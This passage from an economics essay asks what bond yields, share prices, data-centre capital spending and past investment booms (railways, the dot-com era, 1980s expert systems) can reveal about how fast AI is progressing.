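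This would solve the problem of the implausibly large total, because investors' expectations would have moved back and forth. It also suggests that investors care less about the technology than about who will profit from it, since open and closed models work in much the same way. But Björkegren warned that he had little data, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. He also found no clear difference between releases that shortened the Metaculus forecasts and those that lengthened them. Andrews and Farboodi did find such a difference in their revised sample of only closed models, and got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

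The asset manager PIMCO has also reported that long-term yields tended to fall around major AI releases. This is hardly independent confirmation, because its analysts studied the same bond market in the same years.

None of these explanations has strong support yet. But if either Maresca or Caballero is right, real rates could stay low even while investors expected AI to transform the economy, so low rates would be much weaker evidence for long timelines than previously argued. Chow and colleagues' argument is still most convincing for the most extreme scenarios. Halperin told Roytburg that growth of 5% or 10% or more would "swamp everything else". If most investors were confident that such growth was coming soon, real rates would stay below 3% only under very unusual conditions.

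### Why share prices are harder to interpret

A government bond promises fixed payments, so a change in its price mostly reflects a change in how people value future money. The owner of a share gets part of a company's future profits, which can change too. If a company will pay D per share next year, the payment grows at a yearly rate n, and investors require a yearly return of k, the share is worth

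price = D / (k − n).

A share is worth $100 if it will pay $5 next year, its payments then grow 3% a year, and investors require an 8% return. If AI raises the growth of payments to 4%, the price rises to $125. But faster growth across the economy should also raise interest rates, and therefore the return investors require. If that return rises to 9%, the price goes back to $100, and if it rises to 10%, the price falls to $83. So investors could become much more optimistic about AI without share prices rising.

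The risk of extinction makes share prices even more ambiguous. In the simple formula, the prospect of either fast growth or extinction raises interest rates, but extinction would make every share worthless. A rising share price could therefore mean that investors expect AI to be more useful, or that they are less worried it will cause extinction. This ambiguity is one reason Chow and colleagues wrote *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their original post.

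Even without these complications, a more capable product doesn't always make more profit. Suppose an AI company sells 100 million tasks a year at $1 each, and each task costs it 60 cents. Its profit is $40 million. A better model then triples demand, but rivals have improved too, and competition forces the price down to 70 cents. If the cost per task stays the same, the company earns 10 cents on each of 300 million tasks, or $30 million. Shareholders' profit has fallen by 25%, even though the model is better and customers are getting three times as much work from it.

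Halperin had this kind of competition in mind when he compared OpenAI and Anthropic to the taxi companies Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. He told Roytburg that stocks "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things".

The market's reaction to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates his complaint. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said Astra had achieved AGI. On the next trading day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors were rewarding the companies that depended most on OpenAI. He said traders often sell Nvidia shares to raise money for other purchases. If he was right, Nvidia's fall had nothing to do with whether traders believed Huang.

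Anthropic's stock market listing has since given investors a way to value a leading AI laboratory directly. But the company's share price reflects expectations about Claude's capability, rivals, costs and interest rates, so a rise in the price alone can't show which of these has changed.

### When technical progress lowered a share price

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost only about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, which cut its market value by nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

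Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer chips. That fear was consistent with rapid progress in AI, because getting the same performance from less computing power is a technical advance. Someone who measured progress by Nvidia's share price would have concluded that day that AI had suffered a serious setback.

Others expected cheaper AI to help Nvidia, because people might use so much more of it that total demand for chips would rise. The shares recovered about half of their loss the next day. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion by summer 2026, up 106% in a year. Demand for its chips did not collapse, although nobody can tell how much Nvidia would have sold without DeepSeek's advance.

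The timing also suggests that share prices don't absorb technical news immediately. DeepSeek published its report on V3 in December 2024 and released R1 a week before the crash. Specialists who had read the report and tried the model could have known most of what mattered before prices fell. The price may have moved when it did because many investors noticed the news at the same time, or saw that other investors were noticing it.

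### Official warnings about AI valuations

Central banks and international institutions have warned that the shares of AI companies may be too expensive. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to Britain's financial system, judged that share prices appeared stretched, especially those of technology companies focused on AI. US shares were almost as expensive relative to the previous ten years' profits as they had been at the peak of the dot-com boom, though they looked less extreme relative to the profits analysts expected for the following year. The committee repeated its concern in December 2025.

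Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, also said in October 2025 that valuations were approaching the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. She warned that a sharp fall could reduce global growth.

These warnings are mainly about whether AI companies will earn enough to justify their share prices. The difference between the Bank of England's two comparisons matters because shares that look expensive next to past profits may be reasonably priced if profits grow quickly. Officials have no special knowledge of how fast profits will grow. They are also responsible for preventing financial crises, so they have good reason to warn of a crash even when they think it is fairly unlikely.

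The Bank of England's committee listed slow progress and stronger competition among the possible causes of a fall in prices, but also conceptual breakthroughs that would change how much infrastructure AI needs. Such a breakthrough could make AI much more capable and still lower prices, because it could leave the owners of data centres with equipment that nobody wants to rent at the expected price.

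## What spending on data centres and start-ups says about AI

Capital expenditure may be better evidence than share prices of what informed people believe about AI, partly because it is harder to reverse. An investor can sell shares in an AI company the next day, but a company that has built a data centre can't recover its money as easily, because the chips lose value quickly and other companies may not want the building. The managers who approve such spending also know more about AI than most traders do.

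### How much the largest companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. The 2026 figure comes mainly from the companies' forecasts early that year, and the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate.

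| Year | Capex of the five companies | As a percentage of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate, because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

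By late October 2026 the plans had grown. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. According to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investor website, Oracle plans to spend another $92.5 billion in its financial year ending in May 2027. That brings the total for the five companies to roughly $820 billion.

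Published totals for capital spending differ by a few billion dollars, partly because some include leased equipment. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts Amazon's third-quarter capital spending at $75.8 billion. Fitzgerald puts it at $78.7 billion, including leases.

Estimates for 2027 vary much more. The rating agency Moody's thinks the five companies and CoreWeave could together spend over $1 trillion, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports that Colette Kress of Nvidia predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest spenders, but Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in high expectations.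 The companies themselves have said only that they will spend more.

### Working backwards from spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter used these figures to infer what managers believe. A sensible company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth only just earns back its cost. They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a return of 15%, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. In symbols,

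α × (z / K)^(1 − α) = r + δ.

- K is the amount of equipment.
- z is productivity.
- α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the equipment, here one third.
- r is the required return.
- δ is the yearly loss of value.

The left-hand side is what the last dollar of equipment earns. It falls as a company buys more equipment and rises with productivity. If productivity doubles, the company can own twice as much equipment before the last dollar stops breaking even. So if r and δ stay the same, a rise in the amount of equipment companies want implies an equal percentage rise in the productivity they expect.

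The calculation then takes four steps:

1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced the 25% of their equipment that wore out, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose that AI productivity had become x times as high by 2024. The companies then want 620x billion dollars of equipment. They have to buy 620(x − 1) of new equipment, replace 155 in the first year, and replace 155x in each of the next three years.
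4. Setting 620(x − 1) + 155 + 465x equal to 2,452 gives x ≈ 2.7.

If managers spend this much and expect to break even, they must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its previous level. The companies would end up with about $1.7 trillion of equipment, which would have to earn about $670 billion a year, or 40 cents per dollar of equipment.

That is a lot of money, but it is only about 2% of US GDP, and AI could earn it without being AGI. Executives mostly justify the spending in ordinary business terms. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told investors he expected its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence when Amazon and Google presented their latest results.

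### From one jump to the forecasts for 2030

The 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity would add about 5% to US GDP by 2030. In their more dramatic scenarios, Wachter and Wachter assume that AI productivity has a 50% chance of jumping by the same factor again in 2029, and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
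| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The paper puts the extra growth in the top scenario at 58 percentage points in its abstract and conclusion, but at about 40 in its introduction. The higher figure fits the rest of the calculation. AI starts at 3.1% of the economy, so the other sectors produce 96.9 out of every 100 dollars, and the model keeps their output constant. If they end up with 61.3% of the economy, the total must be 96.9 / 0.613 = 158, or 58% growth.

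However, only the first jump comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty about whether another jump will happen, so the 58% does not measure what investors or managers expect. Even the 5% is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

The first jump in the model, which made AI 2.7 times as productive, also happened before the spending began, and the companies are still catching up. Taken literally, the result supports the claim that AI is already very useful, but not that it is still improving fast.

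### How much depends on the assumptions

The estimate for 2027 doesn't change the result very much. If the companies spent only as much in 2027 as the forecast for 2026, the same formula would give 2.4 instead of 2.7. If they cut their spending by half, back to the 2025 level, it would still give 2.0. With the higher figures from the autumn, $820 billion for 2026 and Nvidia's $1.3 trillion for 2027, it gives 2.9.

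The starting point matters more. If half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and that amount stayed constant, the factor would be 4.4. If the equipment lasted six years instead of four, the factor would be 2.3. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), calls the lifetime of AI chips the most influential assumption in estimates of the total cost of the build-out. It puts that cost at about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. But this figure is based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so it is not separate evidence that people will want to use that much AI.

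The assumption that companies maximise their value is harder to defend. The required return cancels out of the calculation only if it stays the same, and managers in a boom may settle for less. If they used to insist on 15% and now accept 5%, the same spending would imply that productivity had risen to only 1.7 times its earlier level. If they now accept just getting their money back, the figure would be 1.3 times.

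Shareholders seem to have doubts about this spending. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day after it kept to its spending plan, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), although it had also reported slow growth in advertising. Shareholders can't always stop a manager they disagree with. Meta plans to raise money by issuing new shares without voting rights, which will help Mark Zuckerberg keep control of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

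The managers know how much computing their customers use and order, and some can test models that nobody outside has seen. But some of the largest orders come from AI laboratories. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon in 2027 rests partly on agreements to supply computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies are too optimistic about their own products, Amazon's spending is based partly on the same mistake.

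Finally, productivity in this model measures how much valuable output the companies get from their equipment and staff, which is different from AI capability. Productivity could rise because AI systems can do more, but also because more people start using the same systems or because computing is scarce and customers pay more for it. Capability can also improve in ways that reduce spending, as investors feared after DeepSeek's release.

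Wachter and Wachter accept that their method measures what managers believe, which may not be true. In slides from May 2026, they called the estimate an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may be collectively too optimistic or betting on the wrong technology. Their paper also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low, such as managers being too cautious or holding back investment to protect a monopoly.

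### Long shots

Investors don't need to expect a start-up to succeed if success would pay well enough. A stake that pays 50 times its cost if the start-up succeeds, and nothing if it fails, breaks even at a 2% chance of success, because 0.02 × 50 = 1. A fund that bought fifty such stakes, each with a 2% chance of success, would have a 36% chance of picking no winners if the outcomes were independent. The investors fergusq complained about, who would fund almost any AI project with qualified staff, may understand these odds.

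The longer an investor has to wait for a return, the higher the chance of success has to be to justify the investment. If success would return 50 times the investment after ten years, and the investor requires 15% a year, the start-up needs about an 8% chance of success. The investor can therefore back it while still thinking that it will almost certainly fail.

But the explanation works less well for large companies. For new shareholders to make 50 times their money, Anthropic's value would have to rise from about $1.3 trillion to $65 trillion, roughly twice what the United States produces in a year. An investor who thinks the shares could at best become five times as valuable, and would otherwise be worthless, needs at least a 20% chance of success to break even.

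A lender needs much more confidence in a company than a shareholder does. If a lender charges 10% interest on a one-year loan and would lose all the money if the borrower failed, the chance of repayment must be at least 91% for the lender to break even on average. A loan can therefore be evidence of more confidence than a purchase of shares, even though shareholders usually sound more enthusiastic.

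Data centres can be useful even if the most ambitious hopes for AI fail, so building one isn't much like buying a lottery ticket. Suppose a data centre will earn back three times its cost if AI transforms the economy, and 90% of its cost from ordinary customers if it doesn't. The owner would break even on average if the chance of a transformation were about 5%. If ordinary customers would cover the full cost, the owner could build it without believing in a transformation.

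Mathers argues that investment is evidence against putting the probability of AGI as low as one in a thousand. This works only if the investors would lose money without AGI. If they could profit from good chatbots and coding tools, their investments are consistent with any probability of AGI, however low. The investments do show that some people with money at stake expect AI to be profitable.

### Spending to keep up with rivals

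A company may also invest because it fears what will happen if only its competitors do. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year, and an AI system costs $20 billion a year to run. If only one company has the system, it takes $30 billion of the other's profit.

A company earns $60 billion with an AI system and $50 billion without one if its rival has none. If the rival has one, those figures fall to $30 billion and $20 billion. Each company therefore earns more by paying for AI whatever the other does, but when both pay, each earns $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would earn if neither did. Together they spend $40 billion a year on a technology that adds nothing to their combined profit.

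Google is in a somewhat similar position. It has added more AI to its search engine to keep users who might otherwise switch to chatbots, and The Business Times reports that this has made search less profitable. The decision may still be right if Google would otherwise lose those users to a competitor.

Wachter and Wachter also discuss this problem, citing 1980 work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on winner-takes-all research races. Each competitor invests as if it might win, so together they invest more than the prize justifies. When Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company separately, the implied rise in productivity was 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

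These figures show that the total doesn't depend on one reckless company. But they don't rule out a race, because every company in a race would appear to expect a gain. Oracle's figure is less impressive than it looks, since Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022 and almost any large project would have multiplied that.

But in the example above, neither company would pay for AI unless customers preferred the company that had it. Competitive spending is therefore reasonable evidence that managers think AI already matters to customers, or soon will. It is much weaker evidence that the companies will earn a good return, because competition may use up the profit.

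### Suppliers that pay their customers

Some of the money in AI moves in a circle, from a supplier to a customer and back. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy about $60 billion of chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. As part of the deal, AMD gave Meta a *warrant*, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and Meta earns it gradually as it buys the chips (Cape Fear Advisors, *Meta, Adding It Up*, 2026).

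In October, AMD said it would invest $1 billion in new Meta shares. Nvidia, which had agreed to sell Meta about $50 billion of chips, said it would invest $3 billion. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026) points out that these investments are small next to the orders. AMD's is less than 2% of what Meta is due to pay it, and Nvidia's is 6%.

If AMD's shares traded at $200, for example, the warrant would be worth $32 billion, more than half the $60 billion price of the chips. In effect, Meta gets a large discount, which grows if AMD's shares rise. Counting the whole $60 billion as a measure of Meta's belief in AI therefore overstates what Meta gives up.

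Chip suppliers can afford to invest generously in their customers because their chips are so profitable. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre chips at roughly 75%, so chips that sell for $10 billion cost it about $2.5 billion to make. Suppose a supplier with that margin invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The supplier gets its $10 billion back and is out of pocket only by the roughly $2.5 billion the chips cost to make, so it breaks even if its stake turns out to be worth a quarter of the official price.

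This reasoning assumes that the supplier couldn't have sold the chips to anyone else. If other customers were waiting to pay $10 billion in cash, the supplier would be giving up $10 billion. Supply seems tight now. Key4biz reports that customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028. So circular deals are more suspicious when chips are plentiful, and a supplier that starts financing its customers during a glut is probably trying to hide weak demand.

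Some deals leave the supplier with more of the risk. In a $63 billion arrangement that Broadcom announced in October, a new company will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value, according to Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*. The banks involved may therefore be relying more on Broadcom's guarantee than on their own opinion of Anthropic or its technology.

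### Fund managers who follow one another

Fund managers who copy one another to protect their reputations can also switch from buying to selling together. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that a Bank of America survey in November 2026 found the largest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006. Selling to match other managers is no better evidence about AI than buying to match them.

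The same survey makes it harder to argue that the big technology companies spend only to please the stock market. Just 16% of the fund managers wanted companies to increase their capital spending, the lowest proportion since May 2020. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had already told investors they expected to spend more in 2027, and their shares had fallen.

### Why spending is still harder to fake than a statement

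Large investments are better evidence that a company believes in AI than public praise is. An executive who privately thought that AI had stalled would lose little by praising it in public, but would be much less willing to spend $200 billion a year on it.

This argument is strongest when a company spends money it has earned elsewhere and would bear any loss itself. PYMNTS Intelligence calculated that the five large companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Their operations still covered about 86% of the total, but only Microsoft's covered all of its own spending.

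The others have used their reserves or raised money. Alphabet increased a sale of shares and similar securities to $84.75 billion in June, and Meta now plans to raise $97.5 billion, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*. LaC News24 reports that the five companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

Alphabet can repay its debts from advertising even if its data centres lose money, so investors could buy those bonds without being confident in AI. Elon Musk said in October that companies had great difficulty borrowing unless they earned substantial revenue from something other than AI data centres. Musk is not neutral, because his company SpaceX builds AI data centres too. If he is right, lenders are more confident in search advertising and online shopping than in AI.

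The five companies' judgements are not independent, because the companies watch each other, buy from the same chip manufacturers and rent computing to some of the same laboratories. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than agreement among five executives giving speeches, because each company's management had to approve its own budget and explain it to its own shareholders.

### Which kinds of money reveal most

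The table ranks kinds of spending by how well they indicate whether informed people think AI is, or soon will be, useful enough to pay for itself. The ranking is a judgement, and a particular deal may belong higher or lower.

| Rank | Kind of money | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment that a company buys with its own earnings after testing AI models itself | The managers have inside knowledge and the company bears the loss, but fear of rivals may inflate the amount |
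| 2 | Loans that only revenue from AI can repay, with no guarantee from a supplier | The lender needs a high chance of success, but usually knows less than the borrower |
| 3 | Large stakes bought by investors who have seen a company's private accounts and have nothing to sell to it | The buyers have studied the company, but may hope to resell at a higher price |
| 4 | Small stakes in many start-ups | The investors think success is possible, but may expect most of the companies to fail |
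| 5 | Investments, discounts and guarantees from suppliers | Part of the money is a cost of selling chips |
| 6 | Shares that index funds buy automatically | The fund managers have made no judgement about AI |

Data centres funded by selling new shares belong between the first and third ranks. The managers know just as much as before, but the new shareholders bear part of any loss. Announced plans are weaker evidence than money already spent, because a company can still change them. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries by other companies.

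None of these payments is strong evidence that AGI is near, since each could make sense without it. An investment would be strong evidence only if nothing but AGI could justify it, and if the investor had good information and would bear the loss. A company that spent far more than it could ever earn back from ordinary customers might qualify, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish that company from one that had overestimated how much its customers would spend.

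Cuts in spending need the same careful interpretation. In the November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. If a company cut its budget because its unreleased models were worse than it had expected, that would be strong evidence of slower progress. But a new data centre can wait years to be connected to the electricity grid, and up to ten years in some parts of Europe, according to Key4biz. A company that builds less for that reason may be just as confident in AI as before.

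## Investment booms in earlier technologies

People who doubt that AI companies will earn back what they spend often compare the present boom with British railways in the 1840s or the internet in the 1990s. Many investors lost money in both, but trains and the internet worked. How often heavy investment has gone with real technical progress is therefore a separate question from how often the investors profited.

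### What a bubble is

Economists traditionally define a *bubble* as a price above an asset's fundamental value, meaning what its future profits are worth today. This definition is hard to apply to a new technology, because nobody knows what those profits will be. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. A price of $10 billion is fair, but nine times out of ten the shares will collapse and the price will seem to have been too high.

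Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, use *boom and bust* for any large rise in prices followed by a large fall. They call it a bubble only if many novice investors arrived during the boom and there was a popular story about how everyone would get rich. The economist Eugene Fama, who is closely associated with the efficient market hypothesis, uses a stricter definition that requires the price rise to be irrational and the fall to be predictable.

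None of these definitions depends on whether the technology works. "AI is a bubble" and "AI is advancing quickly" can both be true.

### Which innovations had booms

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. Its statistical tests detected a rapid rise and later fall in the share prices of the companies behind 73% of them. The swings were larger for more radical and more visible innovations, and for those that helped other industries grow, as smartphones did for apps.

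The companies' shares also beat the market from the beginning to the end of the bubble. Investors who bought early and held through the fall therefore did well on average, though those who bought near the top may have lost heavily.

The 73% figure is the probability of a boom given an important innovation. To treat a boom as evidence of progress, we also need to know how often disappointing technologies have booms, and we can't learn that from a sample of major innovations. A boom would be no evidence if 73% of disappointing technologies also had one, but if only 20% did, a boom would be about 3.7 times as likely for an important innovation as for a disappointing technology.

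Goldfarb and Kirsch asked why some innovations produce booms and others don't. They studied 58 that appeared between 1850 and 1970, using share prices and old newspapers, and then tested their explanation on 30 more recent ones. They concluded that a bubble is more likely under four conditions:

1. People are unsure how companies will make money from the technology, or which companies will.
2. Investors can buy shares in *pure plays*, companies whose fortunes depend on that technology.
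3. The technology makes a good story.
4. Novices can easily invest.

The fourth condition is partly built into Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble, so its link with bubbles is less impressive than it seems. Their comparisons between technologies are still useful. They found a boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, which transformed the treatment of children with diabetes. A very important advance can happen without a boom.

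Their best example is electric arc lighting, because the same technology reached two cities with different stock markets. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed his company. Its shares were hard to trade, and no bubble followed. In London, small investors could buy shares and pay up to two weeks later. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and in May shares in the British Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days. The lamps were equally good in both cities, so the London boom was evidence more about the stock market than about lighting.

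Telephone shares rose for another reason unrelated to technical progress. In 1879 the National Bell Telephone Company struggled to get $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months, although the telephone had hardly changed, it sold the last of them for $600, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, after the telegraph company Western Union had agreed to stay out of the telephone business.

In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of 8 on the book's scale of bubble risk. Aviation and broadcast radio both had bubbles and still became very useful.

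### What happens after prices double

Fama argues that nobody can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. To test this, *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) examined the 40 times since 1928 that the shares of a US industry had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. In the other 19, investors gained another 46% on average over the same period.

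After the 40 sharp rises, returns averaged 7% in the first year and zero over two years, about the same as the market's. Fama was mostly right that a sharp rise doesn't predict unusually low returns. But it does predict a higher chance of a crash. Crashes otherwise happened in only 14% of two-year periods in the US data. The table shows how often crashes followed rises of different sizes.

| Minimum rise over two years | Crashes in US industries | Crashes in other countries |
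|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Crashes are more predictable than returns because prices often keep rising before a crash. In the 21 US crashes, an investor who bought as soon as the price rise met the test would have gained 30% on average by the peak.

The 40 cases are not independent, since four of them belonged to the dot-com boom. They also include coal in the 2000s, which attracted investors because commodity prices were rising, not because of a new technology. But the study is relevant to AI because Greenwood and colleagues found that sales growth didn't help distinguish the US booms that crashed from those that didn't. Rapidly growing revenue is good evidence that customers want a product, but it doesn't protect shareholders who have paid too much.

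### How prices can fall when a technology succeeds

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that even sensible investors can produce a boom and bust around a technology that succeeds. In their model, a few small companies try out a new technology while the rest of the economy keeps using the old one. Nobody knows how much more productive the new technology is, but everyone learns by watching the small companies. The whole economy adopts it only if

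expected gain ≥ −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ².

- The expected gain is in productivity per year.
- κ is the share of capital lost in switching.
- A is a number of years, which is larger the longer the technology will be in use.
- γ is people's aversion to risk.
- σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain.

If switching to a new technology costs 10% of capital, the effective horizon (A) is 10 years and risk aversion (γ) is 3, the gain needed to justify switching depends on how uncertain that gain is. When the standard deviation of the gain (σ) is 2 percentage points, the expected gain must be at least 1.5 points a year. When σ is 4 points, it must be at least 2.7 points a year. People therefore wait for good evidence before they adopt an uncertain technology.

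That evidence affects share prices in two ways. Good results raise the profits investors expect from the small companies, which pushes prices up. But as adoption becomes more likely, the technology also becomes riskier to own. While only a few small companies use it, a disappointment barely affects an investor who owns many other things. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, a disappointment would hurt all the investor's other assets too, so the investor demands a higher return, which pushes prices down.

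The share-price formula given above, D / (k − n), shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a share is expected to pay $5 next year, its payments grow 3% a year and investors require an 8% return, so it is worth $100. Good news about the technology raises next year's expected payment to $8, and the price rises to $160. Later the expected payment rises again, to $9, but investors now require a 13% return, so the price falls to $90 even though the technical news has been good throughout.

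Investors in the model never expect this fall. It looks predictable only to historians, who study technologies they know the economy adopted. When a new technology turns out not to be productive enough, the economy never adopts it and the risk never spreads.

Pástor and Veronesi found the patterns they predicted in US data for railways before the Civil War and for the internet. Between 1997 and 2002, for example, technology shares became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market. But they inferred the dates of adoption, around 1857 and 2002, partly from share prices. A banking panic in 1857 could also have lowered prices and made them more volatile, even if railways had no effect. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that models with only rational investors don't explain why novices make bubbles more likely. Pástor and Veronesi's model therefore shows that a crash is compatible with a technology's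 success, but not that the mechanism it describes usually causes crashes.

### British railways in the 1840s

Investors in the 1840s knew that trains worked, because a railway had carried passengers between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830. In 1845 Parliament authorised about 3,000 miles of track, roughly as much as in the previous 15 years combined, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Share prices had roughly doubled in a few years. Railway investment later reached 7% of GDP, about three times the share that Wachter and Wachter gave for investment by the largest American technology companies in 2026.

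By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. But the companies had built much of what they promised, and Britain's network had grown from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000. Demand for railways kept growing for decades, even though many investors now bought safer railway bonds instead of ordinary shares.

Investors overestimated demand for the new railway lines. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand for all of them. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters were among the investors, so even some of the most intelligent people in Britain misjudged railway traffic.

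### The internet and telecoms in the 1990s

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, stood at 1,005 in August 1995 and peaked at 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 it had fallen 77%, to 1,185, and shareholders had lost $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index didn't return to its peak until 2018.

Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the online toy shop eToys. When its shares reached $86, it was valued at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us. Its revenue for all of 1999 was $30 million, about one day's revenue for Toys "R" Us. eToys closed in March 2001. Many professional investors were inexperienced. Venture capital firms less than five years old made 10% of the industry's investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

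Telecoms companies made a similar mistake with physical equipment. In the five years after the United States deregulated the industry in 1996, they spent more than $500 billion on cables, switches and wireless networks, much of it borrowed. Executives at WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards it roughly doubled each year. Over four years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every year.

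A company that planned its network around the first figure would build far too much, and many companies relied on it. Technical progress also made the glut worse, because engineers were learning to send more data through each fibre. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, after an accounting fraud.

The number of people online worldwide grew from about 400 million in 2000 to more than 600 million in 2002, while the share prices of internet companies fell. Someone who judged the internet by those prices would have thought it was failing. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would be big, but most couldn't tell which companies would profit from it, or when.

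### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

AI had an investment boom in the 1980s, based on *expert systems*, programs that applied if-then rules which programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. One of the best known, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

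XCON's savings were good evidence that it could do its job, but not that the same method would work for most other jobs. Expert systems tended to fail in situations their rules didn't cover, and they couldn't learn from their mistakes. Each new rule could conflict with existing ones, so large systems were expensive to maintain. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs. Many companies gave up on expert systems over the next few years.

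In 1982, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project to produce computers that could reason, converse in ordinary language and understand pictures. It spent more than ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) on the project over ten years. The researchers built machines that ran many steps of logical reasoning at once, but came nowhere near the project's goals for language and vision.

The United States and Britain started programmes of about $1 billion and £350 million, partly in response to Japan's. Because these decisions were not fully independent, the spending added less evidence that intelligent machines were close than an observer in 1984 might have thought.

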